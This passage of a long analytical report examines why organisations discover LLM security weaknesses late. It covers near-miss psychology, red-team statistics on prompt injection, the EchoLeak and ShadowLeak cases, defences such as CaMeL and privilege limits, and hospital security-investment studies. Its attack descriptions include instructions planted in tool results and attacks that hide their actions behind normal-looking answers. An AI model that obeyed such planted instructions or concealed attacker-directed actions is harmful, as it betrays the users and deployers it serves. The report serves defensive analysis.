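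How people hear about a near miss also affects how they react. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) reproduces a summary of later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, who found that people take more risks when they interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. *Interpreting near misses* (Sandman, 2014) explains that people take substantially fewer precautions after an account that stresses how well the defences worked, while those who hear an account that stresses luck are about as careful as people who have heard of no near miss.

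FutureSearch's discovery of the poisoned LiteLLM package fits either description. Its managers could truthfully tell staff that an engineer caught the attack the same day, or that the company found out only because the malware had a bug. On this evidence, the first account would make staff less careful, and even the second would not make them more careful.

Sandman calls the research unequivocal, but experiments on computer security have given mixed results. In *Heuristics and biases in cyber security dilemmas* (2013), a near miss made people more likely to choose the safer response when the choices were described as gains. In a second experiment, which described every outcome as a loss, people reminded of an attack that had lost data chose more safely than those reminded of a near miss, and people reminded of a false alarm chose less safely. So a near miss does not always reassure people,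 though an actual loss seems to make them more cautious than a near miss does.

Participants in an experiment have little at stake, so evidence from real projects is useful. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of problems recorded during unmanned NASA missions from 1989 to 2010. NASA was better at recognising near misses, rather than treating them as successes, when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the project. This suggests that managers have some influence over whether an organisation treats a near miss as a warning.

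### Pressure to launch and the cost of objecting

Competition gives organisations a reason to treat uneventful use as evidence of safety. In *Threatening kids with AI*, Dash (2026) says Google's leaders saw ChatGPT's success in 2022 as their own grave failure, because Google's researchers had published the paper underlying LLMs five years earlier. Dash says a crisis followed, although even OpenAI's leaders had not expected ChatGPT to be a hit. This is a commentator's account of the mood and does not show that Google took more security risks as a result.

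Security staff at other companies report pressure too. In a survey by Cobalt, which sells security tests, 48% of respondents wanted a "strategic pause" to improve their defences against AI-driven threats, according to ITPro's *Cyber professionals call for a 'strategic pause' on AI adoption*. A third did no regular security assessments of their LLM deployments.

Career incentives may add to the pressure. A security engineer might object to a launch because of a weakness with a 1% monthly chance of causing a noticed incident. If managers delay the launch, everyone sees the delay, but nobody can tell whether it prevented an incident. If a manager overrules her, there is an 89% chance that no incident will have been noticed a year later, which makes her look overcautious and the manager decisive. Even a near miss might not hurt the manager, given the ratings in Dillon and Tinsley's experiment.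 A company that promotes people on results will tend to reward the decision to launch, even if the objection was sound.

Nobody seems to have measured this effect on AI projects, but related evidence exists in other fields. Van Steen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schuetz and colleagues in which investors valued companies more highly after a near miss with ransomware than when there had been no attack. *Resilience vs vulnerability* (Jung, 2021) found that the closer an event in a hospital came to causing harm, the more the reporting of near misses depended on whether staff felt safe to speak up. If the same is true in software companies, fear of speaking up discourages reporting most when a near miss comes closest to causing harm.

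Vaughan recalls two NASA administrators who approached her after a talk at headquarters. They had noticed that an engineer who worked on Challenger and one who worked on Columbia, the shuttle lost in 2003, had each pushed hard to prevent the accident, then backed off when managers opposed him. The administrators wanted to know why replacing these individuals was not the solution.

### A misjudged risk and a chosen one

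A firm that rationally waits for attacks leaves a risk open because it has compared the likely loss with the cost of defence. NASA made no such comparison with the O-rings. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan's finding that "no one was playing 'Russian roulette'", because the engineering analysis and the safe returns had convinced people that the shuttle was safe to fly.

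After a quiet year, a firm that chose to wait should act differently from one that has drifted. The firm that chose to wait has learned very little from the year, so it keeps the same payment limit. It also keeps paying someone to read the logs, because its plan depends on noticing attacks. The firm that has drifted raises the limit and gives the log reader other work. It then notices fewer attacks, so the next year looks even better. If attackers succeed in 5% of months and the firm now notices one success in ten instead of one in five, its chance of noticing no successful attacks in a year rises from 89% to 94%, although its security has not improved.

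Known faults that stay open are harder to interpret. ITPro reports that Cobalt's customers resolved 69% of the serious faults its testers found across all kinds of system, but only 21% of those in LLM systems. The owners had been told about these faults, so ignorance cannot explain the gap. The percentages alone do not show whether the owners had become used to the risk, decided that repair was not worth the money, or been unable to repair the faults.

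### The hindsight objection

After any accident, investigators look for earlier warnings and almost always find some. Sandman objects that nobody catalogues the near misses that no accident followed. When a tank explodes, he wants to know whether it had more near misses than the tanks that didn't explode. The same doubt applies to a breached LLM system whose owner had relaxed the controls, because owners of unbreached systems relax controls too, often for good reasons. Sandman also defends people who find uneventful experience reassuring. Someone who doesn't know how often a practice causes accidents is right to count each harmless outcome as some evidence of safety, but the quiet-year calculation shows that it is a mistake to give that evidence too much weight.

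Vaughan took precautions against hindsight. She told Times Higher Education (*Risk in the rules*) that she relied on documents from the time and spent years reading them before interviewing NASA staff, because the disaster would have distorted their memories. This makes her account of how people came to accept the risk more credible. However, she chose a case that ended in disaster, so her study cannot show how often accepting risk in this way leads to one.

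A deployer could settle the question for its own systems if it kept the right records before anything went wrong.

| Record | Ordinary judgement | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for relaxing a control | A new test, a repair or a limit elsewhere | Nothing has gone wrong so far |
| Standard for comparison | The one set at launch | The most recent exception |
| Near misses | Someone investigated the cause | Staff closed the case because no harm followed |
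| Objections | An answer to the technical point | No answer, or a reminder of the deadline |

To answer Sandman's objection, the deployer also needs these records for systems that had no incident. If drift is just as common in those systems, it does not explain the breaches. Staff also need to know what counts as a near miss. Van Steen and colleagues point to the EU's NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law, which applies the term to any event that could have harmed data or services but did not, whether or not a defence stopped it. A blocked attempt to send out a file would count under that definition, but the penguins probably would not, unless the deployer chose to include them.

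Even careful records can fail to show drift that began on the first day. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers wrote a series of memos raising concerns about the O-rings. Columbia was lost because a piece of insulating foam struck its wing, and foam had been hitting shuttles since the first flight in 1981. Vaughan found no comparable memos about the foam, because NASA had expected since the design stage that the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles would be damaged and treated the damage as routine maintenance. A company whose staff have regarded prompt injection as a harmless quirk since launch would likewise have no record of concern about it.

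## The view that LLM weaknesses resist discovery and repair in advance

A fourth possible explanation for late discovery is that LLM weaknesses are hard to find before an attack and, in some cases, impossible to repair completely. For example, a company that takes prompt injection seriously from launch day still cannot remove it, because nobody knows how to. The evidence that weaknesses are hard to repair is much stronger than the evidence that they are hard to find.

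### Instructions and data in one stream

SQL injection, an older attack on databases, is a useful comparison. Many websites store records in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. If a careless developer builds each command by pasting in whatever a visitor types, a visitor can change what the command does by typing SQL into a form's surname box. The fix is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the surname separately. The database then treats whatever the visitor typed as data, even if it looks like SQL.

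In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the resemblance between the two attacks is misleading. Both get a system to treat data as instructions, but a database handles commands and values differently, and a parameterised query relies on that difference. An LLM only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, so an application has no way to include text as data and be sure that the model will never obey it. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a fix like the one for SQL injection.

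Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, add that SQL has a grammar, which lets software tell a command from a value. Ordinary language has no grammar that reliably separates the two, and suppliers train models to follow instructions written in it. Suppliers also train models to put the operator's instructions ahead of anything in a document, and applications can mark documents as untrusted. Both measures make a model less likely to follow instructions in a document, but they don't enforce the separation as a database does.

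*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) formalises this argument mathematically. Current models convert all their input, instructions and data alike, into numbers in one shared space. The paper proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in such a model unless something enforces a separation between the two. The proof does not establish how often attacks succeed, and it leaves room for a future design with an enforced separation. Ordinary computers also keep programs and data in the same memory, and engineers have made that tolerable with several layers of protection.

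Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop every attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that false data can mislead an agent that ignores all outside instructions. For example, an invoice that lists an £80 repair at £480 contains no instructions. Insurers have always faced this kind of fraud, but when an assistant pays claims by itself, no person has the chance to question the price.

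### Better models and better attackers

Models have become much harder to manipulate. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) measured this at Google DeepMind with 100 scenarios in which a model uses tools to carry out a user's task. The attacker can insert text into the result of one tool, and succeeds if the model then makes a particular tool call that the user never asked for. The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes and had up to 320 attempts at each scenario. The table shows the results when Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest model tested, ran the attacks.

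| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted for 150 attempts | Scenarios resisted for all 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |

Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are open-weight models, which an organisation can download and run itself. An organisation that chooses one for cost or privacy may get a capable model with very little resistance to prompt injection.

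These percentages do not predict how often real attacks will succeed. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google runs outside its models and gave the attacker harmless goals, so a model could not resist merely by recognising a theft. But attacks still succeeded against even the best model in a third of the scenarios.

Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, in coding tasks. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed 99% of the time, so some tasks must have been much harder to attack than others.

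### What a clean test result is worth

Suppose the imaginary insurer's red team gives its claims assistant 300 malicious invoices and none of them works. If the true failure rate were 1%, the assistant would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing all 300 tests. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, if n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

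A 1% failure rate would still mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the team would need about three million trials without a failure.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that a trial did not detect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them also to ask how thoroughly the trial looked. A red team's findings also depend on how thoroughly it looks. A model can carry out an attacker's instruction and then give the user a normal-looking answer, so a tester who reads only the final answers would miss many attacks of this kind. Most scenarios in a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan required attacks to be concealed in this way. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts in the competition succeeded.

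The rule of three also requires independent trials that resemble real use. If the 300 invoices are all rewordings of one idea, the insurer learns little more from them than from a single trial. An attacker also does not pick invoices at random. Suppose one wording in 10,000 gets through. The red team's 300 random tests have a 3% chance of finding such a wording. A criminal who tries 20,000 wordings on a private copy of the same system has an 86% chance, and can then send any that works to every insurer that uses the system.

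A Google DeepMind experiment shows how much a measured failure rate can depend on the attacker. When three weaker models attacked Gemini 4 Argon, it resisted all 150 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. Someone who treated those scenarios as random trials would have put the failure rate below 3%. The strongest attacker, with the same number of attempts, succeeded in 13 of the 100 scenarios.

Published defences have failed in the same way. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences, most of which had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. Those earlier results came from tests with fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated ones. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. For two defences that add markers or reminders to the text,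 the success rate was as low as 1% with a fixed list and above 95% with adapted attacks.

More testing does not seem to use up the supply of attacks either. In Gray Swan's competition, 464 people attacked 13 models, and every model failed, in between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against each model accumulated at a roughly constant rate until the end. If working attacks had been scarce, successes should have become rarer as people found them. The participants knew more about their targets than most criminals would, so their success rates are probably higher than in real attacks.

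A deployer should therefore ask a tester how many attempts they made, whether they changed their approach after each failure, and which version of the model they attacked, because a report of no successful attacks means little without those details.

### Why so many known flaws stay open

The security-testing firm Cobalt publishes the most detailed figures on repairs. The table draws on Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025), Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), which analyses Cobalt's data, and Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026).

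| Cobalt's tests of LLM systems | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Findings that were serious | 32% | 32% |
| Serious findings that the owner fixed | 21% | 38% |
| Typical time to fix a serious finding | 19 days | 36 days |
| Findings that were prompt injection | 11.5% | 37.6% |

A finding is "serious" if Cobalt rated the flaw high or critical. Across all kinds of system, only 12% of findings are serious. The 32% is a share of findings, not of tests or companies, so it does not mean that a third of LLM systems have a serious flaw. Cobalt's *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2025) nevertheless describes it as a share of tests.

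The change between the two years is also uncertain. The 19 days is a mean and Cobalt calls the 36 days a median, so they may not be comparable. The 2026 analysis covers five years of tests and probably includes many findings from the previous report. If half of its serious LLM findings were old and owners had still fixed only 21% of those, they must have fixed 55% of the new ones to reach 38% overall. The fix rate for newer findings may therefore be higher than 38%. Findings that are only a few weeks old also count as unfixed, which could lower the rate for a fast-growing kind of test.

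The repair rate may be low because the flaws are hard to fix. In TechIntelPro's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in Last Year* (2026), Cobalt's technology chief, Gunter Ollmann, blames it largely on problems inside the models, which a customer's security staff often cannot fix directly. The other possible explanation is neglect. Cobalt's 2025 report describes security teams that join a project late, pressure to launch, and companies that accept a risk because repair would slow them down.

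By a rough calculation, the difficulty of fixing models cannot fully explain the 2025 figure. In 2024, 43.6% of Cobalt's LLM findings were SQL injection, stored cross-site scripting (a website flaw that runs an attacker's code in other visitors' browsers) or careless handling of the model's output. Developers can usually fix all three in the application without changing the model. If the serious LLM flaws were a similar mix of types to the rest, and owners had fixed these three types at the 69% rate usual for serious flaws in other systems, they would have fixed 30% of all serious LLM flaws without fixing any prompt injections, compared with the 21% they did fix.

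The 2026 figures are weaker evidence of neglect by owners. Cobalt gives prompt injection a severity of 34.4%, which appears to be the share of prompt injection findings it rated serious. On that reading, prompt injection made up about 40% of all serious LLM findings. If owners fixed none of those, they must have fixed about 64% of the other serious LLM findings, which is close to the usual 69%. But they could have dealt with some prompt injections by removing a permission. If they fixed a quarter of them, the rate for the other findings falls to just under half, and neglect again becomes a likelier explanation.

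Both interpretations are probably partly right, and neglect is more visible in the earlier data. The clearest sign of neglect is SQL injection, which was the most common flaw in Cobalt's 2024 tests of LLM systems, at 19.4% of findings. David C describes SQL injection as rare in today's websites because developers have had a reliable fix for years.

Managers may also be unaware that repairs are late. Cyentia found that 57% of senior executives believed their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, but only 15% of the staff who do security work agreed. Their answers covered all systems, not only LLMs. Cobalt has a commercial interest in alarming figures, and its customers are not typical because they have all paid someone to look for flaws. Firms that never test may leave even more flaws unrepaired.

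### Flaws that people find before attackers do

The strongest objection to this explanation is that most known weaknesses in LLM systems are ordinary ones. Four-fifths of the vulnerabilities that Wang and colleagues classified were of familiar types that existing methods can find. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues counted 2,130 AI-related vulnerabilities published in 2025, 34.6% more than the year before. They also found many AI servers running outdated software and reachable from the internet, a problem that owners can discover with a routine scan.

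Joos (2026), in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*, reports that it made almost no difference whether a company used an open-source or a proprietary model, which suggests that weaknesses inside models do not cause most breaches. In Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026), 34% of the organisations that reported an LLM incident named prompt injection as a cause, while 44% named shadow AI and 41% careless output handling. This ranking is uncertain because only about 86 of the 450 people surveyed reported an incident, and they could evidently give several causes. Victims may also fail to recognise a prompt injection.

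Researchers do find prompt injections before criminals use them. The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot that Microsoft repaired with no known attack on a customer. Copilot already had a filter for malicious instructions, a tool that removed outside links from its answers, and a list of approved sites from which it could load images. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that each safeguard had a gap and that Aim Labs got past all of them in turn. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while a US government database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

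Willison noted that the theft also required a way to send data out. A deployer can therefore often block the harm even when it cannot repair the weakness in the model.

The same 2026 analysis describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user connected it to Gmail. It was reported in June 2025 and fixed in early August, with no known campaign against users. An attack would have sent data out from the service's own machines, so a customer's security team might have seen nothing in its logs. In both cases outsiders found the flaw, and deployers had little chance of finding it themselves. Public cases also give an optimistic picture, because they would not include a flaw that criminals found first and used quietly.

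AI models are making weaknesses easier to find. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated red-teamer that OpenAI trained against a varied group of defending models, which learned at the same time. In scenarios from Gray Swan's competition, the red-teamer found more working attacks than the human participants had. OpenAI then used those attacks to train GPT-5.6, which became the company's most resistant model up to then, though Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

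Models have also become good at finding flaws in ordinary code. Kurakin and colleagues cite scores from ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can find such flaws and show that they are exploitable. Gemini 4 Argon scored 87.4% and the lighter Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 22.3%. GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, scored 54.4%, so criminals also have a model capable of finding flaws.

AI models' help in finding weaknesses is more useful for ordinary software than for prompt injection. If a model finds a fault in a code library, the maintainer can correct the line and remove the fault from every updated copy. Finding a prompt injection shows the supplier only one wording that works. Training on thousands of such wordings makes successful attacks rarer, but a stronger attacker can look for new wordings.

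### Limiting what the model can reach

David C suggests treating an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning an assistant that an outsider can trick into misusing its authority. The designer should assume that an attacker will eventually control every tool the model can use, and decide whether the consequences would be tolerable.

He recommends a simple rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. While the insurer's assistant reads a claimant's invoice, it should be able to do only what the claimant could do, such as add a document to the claim. It could not approve a payment, because claimants cannot approve their own payments.

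This would end the automatic payments under £500, which may be why the insurer bought the assistant. The insurer could have a claims handler approve each payment, or knowingly break the rule and cap the losses. If the payment system allows at most 20 automatic payments a day, an attacker can take no more than £10,000 a day, however persuasive the invoices are. A better model would reduce how often the insurer loses money, but only the cap limits how much it can lose in a day.

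Limits of this kind must be enforced in ordinary code. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine ways to protect secrets with more than 20,000 attacks. Every one that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application, which checked each answer before it reached the user, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter suits passwords and account numbers, which have a fixed form, but it would have more trouble with a confidential plan that the model had paraphrased.

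More elaborate systems check actions as well as answers. CaMeL, from Google and ETH Zürich, labels each piece of data with its origin and who may read it, and a conventional program checks those labels before any tool runs. This would stop an agent from sending a confidential file to an address taken from a stranger's email, whatever the model's output. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack of the kind it covers succeeded. CaMeL also processed nearly three times as much text, which raises the cost of every request.

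Progent, a similar system, checks each tool call against a list of rules and can work with an existing agent. Its developers reported that it cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. When Narisetty and colleagues tried it with a small open-weight model, it cut the share from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they designed to get around it did no better. They caution that this was one small test. Most systems of this kind have been tested only against fixed lists of attacks, and the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke had also looked strong in such tests. Attackers should find a fixed rule harder to manipulate than a model, but the rule cannot stop a harmful action that it permits, such as sending a customer a false answer.

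Monitoring can reveal an attack while the attacker is still experimenting. David C points out that attackers usually need several attempts, and the failed ones can leave traces in the logs. A deployer that uses a hosted assistant should find out whether the supplier will share its logs, because an attack using a flaw like ShadowLeak may leave no trace in the deployer's own.

Some uses remain too dangerous even after these measures, and David C says an LLM may be the wrong tool for them. The insurer might let its assistant summarise injury claims worth hundreds of thousands of pounds but give it no way to pay them.

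## Whether governance reduces breaches or only adds paperwork

Reviews, restricted permissions and staff to read logs all cost money before any attack happens. If organisations find weaknesses late mainly because they lack governance, those that spend this money early should suffer fewer breaches than similar organisations that don't. If it is rational to wait for an attack before spending, much of the early spending would go on defences against attacks that never happen.

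In Böhme and Moore's model, a defender who waits to invest can suffer more attacks and still be better off, because it spends less on defence. Fewer breaches among early investors would therefore not refute the case for waiting, and a fair test has to count costs as well as breaches.

The best evidence so far comes from American hospitals, which must disclose breaches of patient data. An industry database also lists the security products each hospital uses.

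### Hospitals that invested before a breach

*Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) studied investments in security products such as firewalls, encryption and intrusion detection at 2,386 healthcare organisations, using data from 2005 to 2009. It classed an investment as proactive if the organisation made it before a breach and reactive if it came in response to one.

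They used a Cox proportional hazards model, which medical researchers use to compare how long patients survive under different treatments. Here, survival means time without a breach. The hazard, h(t), is the rate at which organisations that have not yet had a breach have one at time t:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

The baseline hazard h₀(t) is the same for every organisation and can rise or fall in any way over time. Each x is a characteristic of the organisation, such as its investment or its number of beds. Whenever an organisation has a breach, the method compares its characteristics with those of organisations that could have had one at that moment but did not. If the breached organisations tend to have invested less, β for investment is negative. The hazard ratio, exp(β), is easier to interpret. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 0.5 means half the breach rate at every moment.

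Kwon and Johnson report these ratios in their appendix, for a version of the analysis that uses the products' monetary value instead of the number of products. They say its results are consistent with their main analysis.

| Characteristic | Hazard ratio | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive investment, per unit | 0.960 | 4.0% lower failure rate |
| Reactive investment, per unit | 0.998 | No detectable effect |
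| Legal pressure, with no investment | 0.212 | 79% lower failure rate |
| Extra effect of legal pressure on each proactive unit | 1.032 | Cancels most of the 4.0% |

The appendix does not give the size of a unit, so the 4.0% is not a return per dollar. Its 95% confidence interval is also wide, from about 0.93 to 0.99, and overlaps with the interval for reactive investment. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the difference between them is about 1.6 or 1.7 times its standard error, below the usual threshold of about 2. The top two rows alone therefore do not show that proactive investment works better.

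Kwon and Johnson also compare proactive and reactive investment directly. Without legal pressure, proactive investment has a hazard ratio of 0.056, or a 94% lower failure rate. Buying the same kinds of product earlier seems unlikely to explain so large a difference. The groups probably differ in other ways, since an organisation usually becomes a reactive investor by having a breach, and whatever made it an easy target may still be there. Kwon and Johnson include a statistical correction for this self-selection, but its reliability depends on how well it accounts for why some organisations invest early.

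According to a Temple University seminar summary, *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, they also found that proactive investment was associated with smaller breaches and lower notification costs, and that security investment had a larger effect on external attacks than on internal failures.

In Vanderbilt University's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, Johnson replied to researchers who advise watching attacks before allocating money. He thinks they overlook how much an organisation learns from looking for its own weaknesses, and compares early investment to a manufacturer recalling a product before it hurts anyone. He argues that hospitals that invest early spend less and protect patients better, and that hospitals should "stop chasing the past". This is a good reply to the simplest model of waiting, in which defenders learn only from attacks. But the hazard ratios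 do not show that learning is the cause, because they would look the same if early buyers had learned nothing and their firewalls had been running for longer.

The study also tests governance indirectly, because it measured what organisations bought and when. It did not record whether a hospital had a risk owner or whether anyone read the alerts.

### Voluntary and compulsory security

Kwon and Johnson conclude that proactive investment reduces failures more when an organisation makes it voluntarily. Each unit of voluntary investment lowers the failure rate by 4.0%, compared with about 0.9% under legal pressure (0.960 × 1.032 = 0.991). An organisation that has to satisfy a rule may buy what the rule requires without identifying its own weaknesses.

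Laws do not necessarily make security worse. The same table links legal pressure to a much lower failure rate among organisations that invest little, though this advantage shrinks as they invest more. *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), an earlier study of 243 hospitals, similarly found that compliance significantly improved actual security in hospitals with immature security operations but had no effect in mature ones.

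Certification has had mixed results. US hospitals could attest that they met standards for electronic health records, including some on protecting data. In *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, Kwon and Johnson (2018) matched hospitals that attested with similar ones that did not, then compared how breaches changed in each group. Comparing changes removes the effect of any fixed difference between the groups, such as the higher risk at larger hospitals. Attesting hospitals had fewer external breaches at first but did not improve further the following year. Their accidental internal breaches rose, then fell in the longer term. Attestation had no visible link with malicious acts by insiders.

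An AI security standard would probably have the most effect on companies that have done almost nothing to secure their AI systems. It may add little except paperwork for a company that already tests its agents after every change.

### Owning a product and using it

Sociologists distinguish substantive adoption, in which an organisation builds a practice into its daily work, from symbolic adoption, in which it adopts the practice mainly to look respectable. An alarm company's sticker in the window of a house with no alarm is symbolic, though it may deter burglars for a while.

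Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, applied the distinction to more than 5,000 US hospitals and 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. They measured security investment by counting how many of ten technologies a hospital had, from antivirus software to iris scanners. Hospitals with more of these technologies had more breaches, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

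Angst and colleagues could not observe whether a hospital's adoption was symbolic, so they used a growth mixture model, which assumes that the data contain hidden groups and estimates each hospital's probability of belonging to each one. The model separated hospitals by how their breach risk changed over the nine years. In one group the risk stayed fairly flat after 2006, and in the other it climbed steeply. Hospitals likely to be in the climbing group tended to be older, smaller, for-profit or faith-based, to belong to smaller health systems and to adopt less new technology, as the researchers had expected from the theory of symbolic adoption. They had also expected symbolic adoption at teaching hospitals, but found the reverse.

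Angst and colleagues therefore call the climbing group symbolic adopters, but the data don't fully support the name. Hospitals were placed in that group because of their pattern of breaches, so the finding that symbolic adopters have more breaches follows partly from how the group was defined. The hospitals' characteristics give the interpretation some independent support, but a small, old hospital may also have more breaches because it has obsolete computers and too few technicians.

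The symbolic group also seems to be small. In the model, its yearly chance of a breach by 2013 is 37.8 percentage points higher than the other group's, for hospitals with an average number of products. Only 121 of 5,882 hospitals (2.1%) had a recorded breach that year. If the model fits the data, the symbolic group can contain at most about 5% of hospitals (2.1 ÷ 37.8).

The coefficients also show how one more security product was associated with the odds of a breach in each group. In this table, a number above 1 means higher odds.

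| Group | Change in odds per extra product, 2005 | Change in odds per extra product, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive | × 1.46 | × 1.72 |
| Symbolic | × 0.89 | × 1.43 |

The 2005 figure for symbolic adopters and the rise among substantive adopters are too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. Even so, extra products were never associated with fewer breaches in the substantive group. Angst and colleagues acknowledge that substantive adoption brought no measurable improvement, and describe its benefit as preventing things from getting worse.

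Angst and colleagues suggest several reasons why hospitals with more security products did not have fewer breaches. New systems disrupt people's work, and it took at least a year for the risk to level off among substantive adopters. A hospital that advertises its advanced security may attract hackers who want to boast of beating it. Hackers may also take its security products as a sign that it has valuable data. To test whether breaches were causing hospitals to buy more products, Angst and colleagues shifted the two measurements in time, and the results hardly changed.

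Other studies support the milder claim that spending on security is not enough. Gorkhali, Chowdhury and Diouf (2025) found no significant effect from investment alone in hospitals from 2013 to 2017, although it tended to help those that had joined a health information exchange, a network for sharing patient records. *Where is IT in Information Security?*, which followed 260 US-listed firms for eight years, concludes that spending may fail unless a firm is also alert to threats and available defences.

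Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, is a clearer example. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies of real organisations, describes one study in which it reduced the risk of an attacker taking over a Microsoft account by 99%. But when the insurance broker Marsh compared eleven controls across whole organisations, multi-factor authentication was associated with the smallest reduction in insurance claims. This may be because large firms face more skilled attackers. A firm can also truthfully tell its insurer that it uses the control while leaving a few old accounts without it, and an attacker can get in through any one of them.

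### Bigger targets, better managers and closer watching

Hospital size alone could explain the surprising link that Angst and colleagues found between products and breaches. They used size to predict which group a hospital belonged to, but did not adjust for it when estimating that link. Large hospitals own more products and also have more patients, staff and computers to attack. *Hospital Productivity After Data Breaches* compared hospitals that had and had not been breached. The breached hospitals had about $32.4 million of health IT capital on average and the others $10.8 million, which would suggest that IT increases risk if size were ignored. As a share of total assets, the figures were similar, at 4.7% and 4.3%.

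Good management could bias the results in the other direction. A hospital with a competent director may buy security early but have fewer breaches mainly because it also trains its staff well and replaces old machines. Among ransomware victims, 69% of organisations with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. Multi-factor authentication does not restore locked files, so the review of 18 studies suggests that it was a sign of a more mature organisation, which probably also had better ways to recover.

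Causation can also run from breaches to security spending. Shaikh and Siponen (2023), in *Organizational Learning from Cybersecurity Performance*, studied 722 UK firms and found that costlier breaches were more likely to lead to higher security spending, especially when an outsider had discovered the breach. A survey taken afterwards would find that the firms with the worst breaches had some of the largest budgets. Woods and Böhme (2021), in *SoK*, warn that simple correlations between security and harm produce spurious results for reasons like these.

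Better detection can also hide a real improvement, as it can in the surveys of AI incidents. Angst and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of breaches become known, and intrusion detection was one of the ten technologies they counted. Hospitals that bought it could therefore have reported more breaches while suffering fewer.

The hospital evidence therefore gives only modest support for early investment. Kwon and Johnson adjusted for hospital size, and if early investors also notice more of their breaches, the true benefit is larger than measured. But better management could explain some or all of the apparent benefit. The evidence that buying more products reduces breaches is poor.

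### From hospitals to LLM deployments

These findings apply best to the ordinary software in an LLM deployment, which has most of the publicly known flaws, and poorly to the model itself. None of the products that Kwon and Johnson priced would reliably stop a prompt injection, and their data ends in 2009.

The difference between owning a control and using it probably does apply to language models. At middle maturity, the imaginary insurer had a filter for malicious instructions, but it covered only uploaded documents and missed email. The insurer would still have counted as having a filter in a survey. An organisation that buys an AI monitoring product but never assigns anyone to check its alerts is in a similar position.

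In the review of 18 studies of ordinary security, attack surface was the strongest predictor of incidents. One of those studies found that organisations that "harden" their systems, for example by switching off functions they do not need, were 5.58 times less likely to make an insurance claim. Removing an agent's unnecessary permissions also reduces its attack surface, so these results are encouraging for deployers that do this. However, well-run firms are probably more likely to harden their systems, which may explain some of the difference in claims.

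### Studies of AI governance so far

Recent studies of AI governance mostly compare what organisations report about themselves at one point in time. Kroll (2026) surveyed 1,000 security decision-makers in late 2025 and found that 89% of organisations with very low cyber maturity had had an AI-related security incident in the past two years, compared with 54% of those with very high maturity. Kroll, which sells security services, says this demonstrates the value of strong foundations. But respondents rated their maturity after the incidents, so hindsight may have affected their answers, as in IBM's study.

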